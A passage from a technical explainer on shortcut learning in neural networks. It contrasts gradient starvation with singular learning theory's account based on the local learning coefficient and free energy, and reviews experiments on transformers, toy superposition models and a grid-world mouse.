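Another of their experiments shows that a starved feature can be missing even when many examples contradict the feature learned first. The inputs were lists of 32 binary numbers. A hard feature, which required an XOR computation, matched the label 90% of the time. An easy, linear feature matched it less often, but when it matched 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard one. A decoder found the hard feature reliably only in networks that used it, and nonlinear decoders did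 little better. The individual numbers that made up a feature remained about 80% decodable even when that feature was useless for predicting the label, so the networks had kept most of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing it.

This seems to conflict with the result on the digit images, where 1% of contradicting examples was enough. One likely reason is that the training set here had only 256 examples. A network can memorise a few dozen exceptions more easily than it can discover an XOR rule, and once it has memorised them, their error signals shrink too. The slab networks that memorised their exceptions fit the same explanation. Contradicting examples should help most when there are too many to memorise and the starved feature is easy to compute from what the network already computes.

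### Learning order and the strength of a representation

A feature can also leave a faint trace in a network that uses it fully. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several features through separate outputs. In the basic experiment, the easy feature was the value of one binary input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. Each output had its own loss, so learning the easy feature could not shrink the error signal for the hard one. After training, the networks reported both features perfectly on new inputs.

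The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer they could predict from each feature. The easy feature accounted for far more of it than the hard one. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Someone who looked only at this plot might conclude that the network had never learned the hard feature.

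To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later. The gap between the features narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also encode a hard feature in many ways, because it can compute the feature from different intermediate steps. When the researchers counted all the variation that came from the hard feature's inputs, the gap remained large in networks trained on both features at once, but it vanished, and sometimes reversed slightly, in networks trained on the hard feature first. Learning order and the variety of possible encodings together seem to explain most of the difference.

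This is path dependence inside the network that does not change its answers. Comparisons that consider only the function a network computes, like those of Mingard and colleagues, would not detect it. It also shows that features learned early can dominate a representation even when no shared error signal links them to later ones, so a weak internal trace of a feature does not by itself indicate gradient starvation.

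The pattern has exceptions. When trained to report colour, texture and shape, both plain convolutional networks and residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input, learned colour first and shape last. The plain networks represented colour most strongly, but the residual networks represented shape most strongly. Fully connected networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one, but only late in training.

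## How would a Bayesian explain the preference for the simple feature?

On the Bayesian account, the brightness rule starts out more probable because far more settings of the weights produce it than produce a rule that also uses ears. The fuller rule can overcome this disadvantage by fitting the data better. Suppose the brightness rule begins a million times more probable, but gives each correct label a probability of 90%, compared with 99% for the fuller rule. Each picture then multiplies the odds in favour of the fuller rule by 1.1, making it the more probable of the two after 145 pictures.

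This calculation treats each rule, not quite accurately, as a fixed set of weight settings. The best version of a rule is surrounded by many slightly worse versions. A slightly worse version is nearly as probable as the best one after ten pictures, but its probability is negligible after ten million, because its small disadvantage counts once for each picture. So the volume of weight settings that remain probable shrinks as the data grow, and faster for some solutions than for others. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes the consequences.

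### How fast the volume shrinks

Take a single weight $w$ whose best value is 0, and suppose that moving it away from 0 raises the loss by $w^2$. The values that keep the loss within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum run from $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss rises by $w^4$ instead, they run from $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, which is a wider range when $\epsilon$ is small:

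| Loss tolerance $\epsilon$ | Width of the range for $w^2$ | Width of the range for $w^4$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |

The local learning coefficient is the exponent of $\epsilon$, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it in the same way for a whole network. They consider all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own, and ask how their volume $V$ shrinks:

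$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the coefficient (not the ridge penalty of the earlier examples) and $c$ is a constant. For some solutions the volume also contains a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The coefficient is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved.

A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient, and a weight with a separate quadratic effect adds 1/2. In the simplest cases, a coefficient of 5 means ten weights need precise values, and a coefficient of 50 means a hundred do. Classical statistics assumes that every parameter needs a precise value, which would give every solution the same coefficient, half the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have much lower coefficients because many changes to their weights don't change the output.

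*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* studies a small network that squeezes six inputs through two hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. One solution reconstructs five inputs and ignores the sixth, while another reconstructs all six. The two weights and the bias for the sixth input can vary over a range without changing the loss in the first solution, but they need precise values in the second. The coefficient is therefore lower for the first solution (7) than for the second (8.5).

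For larger networks, researchers have to estimate the coefficient. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights and move them at random, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point. They then measure the average rise in loss. Ignoring the pull towards the starting point, this rise is $1/(2n\beta)$ for a loss of $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ controls how freely the weights move. Multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers the coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4.

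### The free energy formula

The posterior weight of a region $\mathcal{W}$ of parameter space is, up to a factor that all regions share,

$$Z(\mathcal{W}) = \int_{\mathcal{W}} e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $L(w)$ is the average cross-entropy per training example and $\varphi$ is the prior density. The factor $e^{-nL(w)}$ is the probability that the weights $w$ give to all $n$ training labels together. The free energy $F$ is $-\log Z$, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight.

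Suppose the best solution in the region has loss $L^*$. Weights whose loss is within $1/n$ of $L^*$ make the training labels at most $e$ times less probable than the best weights do, so they count almost fully. Weights with a much higher loss count for almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL^*}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives

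$$F \approx nL^* + \lambda \log n$$

The first term penalizes a poor fit, and the second penalizes the need for precise weights. This leading-order version omits a constant, which depends on the prior density near the solution and on $c$, and a smaller term in $\log\log n$.

Suppose a shortcut has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and a fuller solution has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 50. Their free energies are:

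| Training examples $n$ | Shortcut | Fuller solution | Posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 395.4 | shortcut |
| 5,000 | 542.6 | 675.9 | shortcut |
| 8,100 | 855.0 | 855.0 | neither |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 960.5 | fuller solution |

The fuller solution halves the loss, but the posterior favours the shortcut until there are about 8,100 examples. The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. They go from more than 80 to 1 for the shortcut at 8,000 examples to more than 80 to 1 against it at 8,200. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition of the posterior. If the omitted constants differed by 10 in the shortcut's favour, the switch would come about 225 examples later.

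*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) states the general rule that the posterior switches to the more complex solution once $\log(n)/n$ falls below the difference in loss divided by the difference in coefficient. In the example, reducing the difference in loss from 0.05 to 0.005 would delay the switch to about 104,000 examples.

The researchers tested the formula directly on the six-input model. Ignoring the sixth input gives a loss of 0.0687, and reconstructing all six gives 0.0482. With constants estimated from the prior, the formula predicts a switch at 601 examples. They sampled from the posterior at various dataset sizes and saw the switch between 600 and 700. Without the constants, the leading-order formula predicts a switch at about 445 examples, well below the observed range at this scale.

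### When both solutions fit equally well

The smaller the difference in loss, the larger the dataset at which the switch happens. If the losses are equal, there is no switch, and the solution with the lower coefficient wins at every $n$ for which the formula holds. The odds in its favour are roughly $n$ raised to the power of the difference in coefficients, so with 1,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

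The standard case of gradient starvation, in which features are fully redundant, is this equal-loss case. Brightness alone classifies every cat and dog picture correctly, so adding ears can't improve accuracy. If brightness needs fewer precisely set weights, the posterior favours a network that ignores ears, and collecting more pictures of the same kind doesn't change that. Gradient starvation also predicts that the network will rely on brightness, provided that it learns brightness faster. An experiment in which a network picks the simpler of two perfect features therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts.

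Under cross-entropy, the losses are not exactly equal, because a network can always lower its loss a little by becoming more confident. In the earlier example with features of strength 3 and 1, using both features gives a larger margin, and so a lower loss, than using feature 1 alone with weights of the same total length. But the difference in loss shrinks as the weights grow. Once their length reaches 10, the two losses differ by less than $10^{-13}$, too little to matter even with a billion examples.

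Volume doesn't always favour ignoring a feature. In the same example, feature 2 had only one weight, and holding it at exactly zero would add a constraint, which raises the coefficient. The volume argument applies only when a feature takes many weights to detect, as ears presumably do. In a network that uses ears, all those weights must have fairly precise values. In a network that relies on brightness, they can take almost any values, as long as their combined output doesn't overturn the brightness rule. In most posterior samples they would then look much as they did in the prior, which suggests the ear detector would usually be missing rather than present and unused.

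In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied a case where two solutions have equal loss. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nests them wrongly, such as "))((". A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets, but a network that counts would wrongly accept all the omitted strings, while one that checks the nesting would reject them. One hundred trained networks averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings, with most of them counting and some checking the nesting.

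Wang and Murfet then added training strings that they expected to change the coefficients of the two solutions. Both rules label these strings correctly. One set contained strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding them raised the estimated coefficient of the nesting solutions and hardly changed that of the counting solutions. All one hundred networks retrained with this set learned to count, and their average accuracy on the left-out strings was 0.4%.

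The researchers expected the second set to favour nesting by making counting more complex. Instead, it lowered the estimated coefficients of both kinds of solution, but lowered those of the nesting solutions much more. This still favoured nesting over counting, and average accuracy rose to 50%. With both sets, the networks moved towards the solution whose coefficient had fallen relative to the other's.

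These results give the Bayesian account some support, but they don't rule out an explanation based on learning dynamics, because new training examples also change the gradients. It is also hard to explain on the Bayesian account why networks trained on the original data learned different rules. If training drew samples from the posterior and the coefficients differed noticeably, nearly all the networks should have learned the same rule. Either the two coefficients were very close or the random starting weights helped determine which rule each network learned.

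The coefficient decides the outcome only if the two solutions make the same predictions as well as having the same expected loss. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, analyse solutions that have the same expected loss but predict differently. On any dataset, one of them will fit better by chance, with an advantage that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ and so eventually outweighs any multiple of $\log n$.

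For example, suppose two features are each right 90% of the time but never wrong on the same example. With 10,000 examples, chance typically shifts the difference in free energy by about 98. A difference of 5 in the coefficients contributes only 46, so the more complex feature could easily have the lower free energy. With fully redundant features, this chance variation disappears because both solutions give the same answer on every example.

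### Simplicity as a short description

Marty and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from data compression. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the same pictures, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the labels, and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. The total length of this two-part code in bits is

$$\underbrace{\text{length}(p)}_{\text{describing the model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)}_{\text{describing the labels, given the model}}$$

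where $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of picture $i$. On average, the second part grows in proportion to the number of pictures $N$. Each model's total is then a straight line that starts at the length of the model's own description and rises at a rate equal to its loss. With few pictures, the model with the shortest description wins. With many, the model with the lowest loss wins. If two models have the same loss, their lines are parallel and the simpler model always wins, as in the equal-loss case of the free energy formula.

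Their digit experiments used a version of the Colored MNIST dataset, with pictures from two sources. In one source, digits of 5 or more were red and lower digits were green. In the other, the colours were reversed. Some experiments also added the watermarks, using a separate bank of patterns for each source. A watermark therefore reveals which source a picture came from, and so whether red means a high or a low digit.

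In the first experiment, three quarters of the pictures came from one source and there were no watermarks. Colour then predicts the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always predicts it. Transmitting each label takes about 0.81 bits with a model that uses only colour, and none with a perfect model of digit shapes. If the shape model took 1,000 bits more to describe, it would be the better choice beyond about 1,230 pictures. The theory therefore predicts that networks rely on colour when data are scarce and switch to shape, the robust feature, as the data grow.

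In the second experiment, the two sources were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. Marty and colleagues also gave each source 50 watermark patterns and flipped 15% of the labels, so shape alone could predict at most 85% of them. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can use colour and watermark together to predict every label, including the flipped ones. That rule takes longer to describe than the shape rule but has a lower loss. The theory therefore predicts that the network will later switch from shape to cues that may fail on pictures from a new source.

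To make numerical predictions, the researchers had to measure the description length of each rule. They isolated one feature at a time by shuffling the others, so that only that feature predicted the label. They trained a network on a small number of pictures, recorded its loss on the next batch, added that batch to the training set and trained a new network. The description length is the total recorded loss minus the fully trained network's loss on the same pictures. A rule is simple by this measure if the network needs few examples to learn it.

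The networks, which had two hidden layers of 256 units, followed the predictions closely. When the researchers varied how reliable each feature was and how many watermarks there were, the dataset sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The networks needed less data to switch to shape when colour was less reliable, and more data to switch away from shape when there were more watermarks. However, they switched gradually, while the theory predicted sudden switches because each candidate model could use only one kind of feature.

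The agreement is less surprising than it would be with an independent measure of simplicity. Marty and colleagues define a feature as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, and then find that such networks prefer simple features when examples are few. The theory does predict, from separate measurements, how much data it takes for one feature to displace another, but it doesn't explain why colour takes fewer examples to learn than shape. Measuring simplicity this way also requires training a new network for every dataset size, which limited the experiments to small images and simple networks.

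The switch from colour to shape doesn't clearly favour the Bayesian account over starvation either. A quarter of the pictures contradicted the colour rule, and larger datasets make such exceptions harder to memorise, so they continue to produce error signals. Larger datasets also meant more gradient steps per pass through the data, and whether extra steps can replace extra data is a separate question.

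The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is closely related to compression. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that if a network can represent the true distribution of the data, some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by about $\lambda\log n$. Their code gives shorter descriptions to models that take up more volume in parameter space. A model's description gets longer as the data grow, because it becomes worth specifying the weights more precisely. In Marty and colleagues' code, the length of a model's description doesn't depend on the amount of data. Urdshals and colleagues also rounded the weights of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over a large part of training, the number of distinct values needed to keep the loss within a set limit rose almost linearly with the estimated learning coefficient.

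### Do trained networks follow the formula?

The formula describes samples from the posterior, but ordinary training doesn't draw such samples. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the match between SGD and the posterior is a hypothesis, not a theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) suggests that an unknown principle, in which the loss and the coefficient are both major factors, shapes the path of training.

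Lau and colleagues trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 with different SGD settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to solutions with lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. The posterior depends on the architecture, the prior and the data, but not on these settings. So SGD may favour the same solutions as the posterior, but the Bayesian account can't fully explain how strongly it does.

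The formula is also exact only in the limit of infinite data. The coefficient measures how the volume shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero, but with $n$ examples the relevant tolerance is about $1/n$. Suppose the loss rises by $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$ as a weight $w$ moves away from zero. Very close to zero the second term dominates, so the coefficient is 1/2. But with 10,000 examples the relevant weights are around 0.1, where the first term is a hundred times larger, and the volume shrinks as if the coefficient were 1/4. The value 1/2 starts to apply only at around a hundred million examples.

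*Programs as Singularities* (2025) likewise notes that the terms of the free energy formula can compete at finite $n$. In the six-input model, the researchers were confident in the formula at around 600 examples but not below about 400, where it also became harder to tell which solution a posterior sample belonged to. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids this limit by estimating the volume itself instead of the exponent. The estimate applies even to networks far from a minimum of the loss, but it gives the probability of finding a network by random sampling, not by training.

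## Does more training act like more data?

The free energy formula compares solutions as the number of training examples grows. Starvation happens while a network trains on a fixed set of examples, and training longer on that set changes the network but not the posterior. Suppose we instead replace every cat and dog picture with a thousand identical copies. The average gradient stays the same, so gradient descent on the full dataset takes the same path. But if we treat the copies as independent pictures, each error counts a thousand times in the posterior, which may then favor a different solution.

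So the formula can explain what a network learns first only if training steps act like extra examples, which they very nearly do in linear regression.

### Linear regression

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares ridge regression with gradient flow that starts from zero and stops early. Both methods treat each principal direction of the inputs separately. Let $s$ be the average squared size of the inputs along one direction. By time $t$, gradient flow has learned a fraction $1-e^{-ts}$ of the best-fitting weight in that direction. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ learns a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$. Both fractions are largest along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

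If we set $\lambda = 1/t$, the ridge fraction becomes $ts/(1+ts)$, which stays fairly close to the gradient flow fraction. When $ts$ is 0.1, gradient flow has learned 9.5% and ridge 9.1%. When $ts$ is 1, they have learned 63% and 50%. The gradient flow fraction is never more than 1.3 times the ridge fraction. Ali and colleagues use this to prove that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights at any stopping time. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio of the errors never exceeded 1.22, and with the best stopping time and the best penalty, the two errors differed by less than half a percent.

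The penalty can be translated into a number of examples. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$ and the noise in the targets has variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior peaks at the ridge estimate with $\lambda = \sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$. Setting this equal to $1/t$ gives

$$t = \frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Doubling the training time therefore has roughly the same effect as counting every example twice.

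To see what this means for competing features, suppose brightness and ear shape are two numbers with mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the target is exactly the number for ear shape. The weights are then:

| Time $t$ | Gradient flow: brightness | Gradient flow: ears | Ridge with $\lambda=1/t$: brightness | Ridge with $\lambda=1/t$: ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
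| 10 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Gradient flow first learns what the two features have in common, which gives brightness almost as much weight as ears, and later learns how they differ. As more data arrive, the Bayesian estimate goes through the same two stages, because a few noisy examples can't show which of two highly correlated features matters.

Gradient flow also exactly matches the Bayesian estimate for a particular Gaussian prior. At time $t$, its weights minimise the squared error with a penalty of $s/(e^{ts}-1)$ in each direction. In the example at time 10, the penalty is about 0.06 along the direction that separates ears from brightness and about 0.00000001 along the direction they share. Ridge regression would apply 0.1 to both. But this prior depends on the training inputs and on when training stops, so nobody could hold it as a belief before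 seeing the pictures. The mathematical equivalence is useful, but it doesn't make gradient flow a form of Bayesian inference in any deeper sense.

### Cross-entropy and deep networks

Ali and colleagues left logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy, for future work. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) notes that logistic regression has no optimal solution when the data are separable. In that case, we can't describe training as having learned some fraction of the best-fitting weight, because no such weight exists.

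A weaker result holds for linear models. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that, on separable data, the weights found by gradient descent converge in direction if and only if the ridge-penalised weights do so as the penalty shrinks. When they converge, both have the same limiting direction. This result concerns the limit, so it implies little about a network trained for a realistic number of steps.

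*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) analyses the two paths by splitting each into a part along the maximum-margin direction and a part perpendicular to it. The same split suits the earlier example in which a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. There the maximum-margin direction is the reliable feature, and the perpendicular part is the weight on the shortcut. We can again ask how strong a misleading shortcut would have to be to overturn the model's answer, this time for both methods:

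| Time $t$ | Gradient flow | Ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.1 | 10.9 |

If each weight has prior variance 1, a penalty of $1/t$ corresponds to $t$ examples. The peak of the posterior therefore moves away from the shortcut about as slowly with more data as gradient flow does with more training time, so this slowness is not specific to gradient descent.

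A linear model with a ridge penalty has one optimum, which moves smoothly as the penalty falls. But a deep network can have several separate solutions, and as the data grow, posterior probability can shift from one to another however far apart they are. Gradient descent has to move between them in small, mostly downhill steps. No theorem guarantees that it will reach the same solution, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

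### A switch that training never made

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* studies a six-input model small enough to compare its posterior with its training runs in detail. The model gives each input an arrow in a plane, and a solution that represents five of the inputs arranges their arrows as a regular pentagon. The researchers trained the model with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-input solution so that training would pass through several stages. The loss fell in sudden steps, separated by plateaus that matched solutions the researchers had already identified mathematically. The estimated learning coefficient jumped at each drop in the loss, a pattern the researchers call opposing staircases. Another 400 runs, which started from samples of the posterior at 100 examples, also spent most of their time on such plateaus.

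With 1,000 examples, the posterior has already switched from the five-input to the six-input solution, with odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favour of six inputs according to the free energy formula and its estimated constants. Yet the researchers never saw a network switch from five inputs to six during training. They suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier in the loss, or that the switch is possible but very unlikely at any given step.

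They therefore conjecture that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. This Bayesian antecedent hypothesis allows the posterior to make switches that training never does. They checked it against the transitions they had seen in training and found a Bayesian counterpart for all but two. Those two cases were inconclusive because the predicted switches came at such small sample sizes that minor errors in the constants could remove them.

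The test is also not very demanding. If we ignore the constants, the free energy formula gives a critical sample size for nearly any move to a more accurate and more complex solution, so nearly any such move passes. The hypothesis also doesn't predict when the move will happen during training. For one transition seen in training, from a four-input to a five-input solution, the formula gives a critical sample size of about 380. The network trained on 1,000 examples throughout, so the posterior put more weight on the five-input solution from the first step, but the network still stayed at the four-input solution for a while.

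The experiment shows that the same solutions shape both the posterior and the training runs, which is a closer link than a correlation between two curves. It doesn't show that low complexity held the network on its early plateaus, because nobody changed a solution's complexity while keeping the gradients the same. A saddle point there would also slow training.

### A general method that gives way to memory

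*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* applies the same idea to a larger network, a transformer with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contains 16 input-output pairs. Each input is a list of eight numbers. Eight hidden coefficients, called a task, determine the outputs apart from some noise. The transformer has to predict each output from the pairs before it.

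The training sequences draw on a fixed list of tasks, so the transformer can succeed in two ways. It can estimate the coefficients from each sequence by ridge regression, which works for any task. (The network carries out this regression on its inputs, with no penalty on its own weights.) Or it can memorise the list and work out which task fits the sequence best, which gives a lower loss on the training tasks but fails on new ones.

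When trained on only a few tasks, the transformers memorised them from the start. With 16 to 128 tasks, their predictions first moved towards those of ridge regression and then away, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose. With 362 or more tasks, their predictions approached those of ridge regression and stayed close to them.

The proposed explanation is that the trade-off between loss and complexity shifts during training, as it does in the posterior when data are added. A short list is simple to memorise, so the network memorises it from the start. A longer list makes the memorising solution more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the network should use the general method for longer.

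To test this, the researchers estimated the learning coefficients of fully trained networks. In networks that ended up memorising, the coefficient rose with the length of the list and exceeded the ridge networks' coefficient at about the length where the detour first appeared. Above 32 tasks, the coefficient unexpectedly levelled off, possibly because those networks only approximated the memorising solution.

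This design gives stronger evidence than watching one run, because the researchers changed the number of tasks and found that both the complexity and the course of training changed roughly as predicted. But with more tasks, each one comes up less often, which could slow memorisation by itself. The estimates also come from finished networks, so they don't show complexity rising within a single run.

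The longest lists are the hardest to reconcile with the analogy. Memorising a finite list always gives a slightly lower loss, so with enough data the posterior should always switch to memorising. The transformers never switched when the list was longer than the threshold. The researchers suggest several possible reasons: too little capacity, too little training, a decline in the network's ability to change, or a real difference between training and Bayesian inference. Their preliminary analysis didn't settle the question.

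### Heading for the corner first

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret is the gap between its expected reward and the best possible. Regret replaces the loss in the formula, and $n$ becomes the number of episodes the agent has experienced. The proof requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds, for example, if every action has a predictable result and the network can represent an optimal policy.

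Each update uses new episodes, so training and data grow together here, and the theory matches the experiment more closely than it would with a fixed dataset. A gap remains because SGD changes a single set of weights, while the posterior covers all possible sets of weights. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relationship between SGD and the posterior an open challenge. They use the theory to predict that training should move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

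They tested this on a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest, so going to the corner was rather like a shortcut that failed in many episodes. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner and pick up the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 runs, the average learning coefficient was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

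In the last stage, the coefficient gradually fell again while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so the estimate isn't just an inverse measure of regret. The fall also means complexity doesn't always rise during training.

Elliott and colleagues also varied how quickly the reward shrank with each step the mouse took. When it shrank more slowly, detours reduced the reward less, and the mice took longer to reach the second stage. In some settings every run skipped that stage, and in one setting only some did. The free energy formula predicts a later switch when the gap in regret is smaller. But a smaller gap in reward also tends to give weaker gradients, so an account based only on gradients would predict the same delay. The study replicates the staircase pattern in a new setting, with a theorem supporting the complexity measure, but it doesn't separate the effect of complexity from that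 of the speed of learning.

### Adjusting the posterior for what training can reach

These three studies compare the order of stages in training with the order in the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, instead ask where SGD ends up after a long run. They treat the weights late in training as a particle that diffuses through a porous material such as rock. Besides the learning coefficient $\lambda$, they use a second number, the spectral dimension $d$, which describes how quickly the particle spreads through the low-loss space near a solution. Under their assumptions, the weights within one region settle into the distribution

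$$p(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/D}, \qquad D = \xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d}$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $\xi$ is a length scale that the researcher chooses, and a constant has been set to 1. In the posterior, the factor multiplying the loss would be the number of examples. Here it is $1/D$, which depends on how easily SGD moves around in that region. The result is a posterior modified by accessibility, in which two regions can have different weights even if their losses and priors are the same.

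To test this, the researchers trained many identical networks on a version of the two moons data and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than their approximation of the posterior did. After they adjusted for accessibility, the two distributions were almost the same.

That agreement deserves some caution, because the researchers chose $\xi$ by checking which value fitted best. The choice can even reverse the correction. If $\lambda$ is 1.5 times $d$, then $D = 1/\xi$, which is 0.5 when $\xi$ is 2 and 2 when $\xi$ is 0.5. The paper describes $D$ as larger where the learning coefficient is small, but for a fixed $d$ this holds only if $\xi$ is greater than 1, and the fitted value was 0.5. The researchers also approximated the posterior with a sampler that follows noisy gradients. Such a sampler may miss the same remote solutions as SGD, which would make SGD and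 the posterior look more alike than they are.

The paper's measurements of how far the weights moved are useful even without the fitted correction. In a small language model trained further on its original data, this distance grew as about $t^{0.33}$, so doubling the training time increased it by about 26%. In an image classifier with a low learning rate, the exponent was 0.004, so doubling the time increased the distance by only 0.3%. A network that moves this little with further training is unlikely to find a distant solution, however high that solution's posterior probability.

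The theory assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it doesn't fully cover optimisers such as Adam. It also describes the distribution only inside a region where $D$ is roughly constant, so it doesn't give the chance of crossing from one region to another, a crossing the six-input model failed to make.

### When the better solution is out of reach

In the earlier example, the shortcut had a loss of 0.10, the fuller solution had a loss of 0.05, and the posterior switched to the fuller solution at about 8,100 examples. With a training set of 20,000 examples, the posterior overwhelmingly favours the fuller solution throughout training, so a network that relies on the shortcut after a thousand steps does not match that posterior. The network may be passing through solutions in order of complexity, as the mice and some of the transformers seem to have done, or the shortcut may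 have starved the other feature. The staircase pattern fits both explanations, because a shortcut that starves a harder feature also keeps the network at a simple solution with a higher loss.

More training does not act like more data if the network never leaves the shortcut, and the posterior is then an even poorer guide to why the network uses it. In the three-point regression problem of Boursier and Flammarion, gradient flow stays at the straight line forever, although a better solution exists. Copying the three points a thousand times would make the posterior weight of the line negligible, but gradient flow on the average loss would still follow the same path to the line.

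A starved feature can be in the same position. The solution that uses it may hold nearly all the posterior weight and still be hard to reach, because the early feature has left too little error signal, or because every small change towards the better solution first raises the loss. So if a network still doesn't use a feature after long training, that isn't evidence that the posterior favours solutions without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the network's loss and learning coefficient with those of a network that does use the feature, perhaps one trained first on pictures of equal brightness.

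## Which predictions differ, and what have the tests found?

Most experiments so far fit both accounts, because the feature a network learns first is usually also the one whose solutions take up the most volume. Four changes to training could distinguish the two accounts: amplifying one feature, reordering the data, changing the optimiser, and training without gradients.

### Amplifying one feature

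Suppose we multiply only one feature's input by a gain $g$. The feature predicts the label as well as before, and a network can cancel the gain by dividing its weights on that feature by $g$.

Gradient descent still learns the amplified feature faster. The gradient for its weights is $g$ times as large, and each change in them moves the logit $g$ times as far, so the feature's contribution initially grows $g^2$ times as fast. In the example with features of strength 3 and 1, a gain of 10 on feature 2 raises its share of the margin from 10% to 92%. If the starvation account is right, a large enough gain should make a starved feature one of those learned early.

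The local learning coefficient, however, stays the same. Let $u$ be the $k$ weights that read the feature and $v$ all the other weights. With the gain, the weights $(u, v)$ have the loss that $(gu, v)$ had without it. Every low-loss region therefore shrinks by a factor of $g$ in $k$ directions:

$$V_g(\epsilon) = g^{-k}\,V(\epsilon) \approx g^{-k}\,c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The constant changes, but the exponent $\lambda$ does not. The same substitution in the formula for posterior weight gives

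$$Z_g = g^{-k}\int_{\mathcal{W}} e^{-nL(u,v)}\,\varphi(u/g,\,v)\,du\,dv$$

The factor $g^{-k}$ is the same for every solution, so it cancels in the odds between any two. The gain can therefore affect those odds only through the prior $\varphi$.

That effect can be large. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and a solution needs weights of total length 10 on the feature. The prior adds $10^2/2 = 50$ to the solution's free energy. With a gain of 10, weights of length 1 are enough, and they add only 0.5. (There is also a cost. The smaller weights need more precise values, which adds $\log g$ per weight relative to a solution that leaves them free.)

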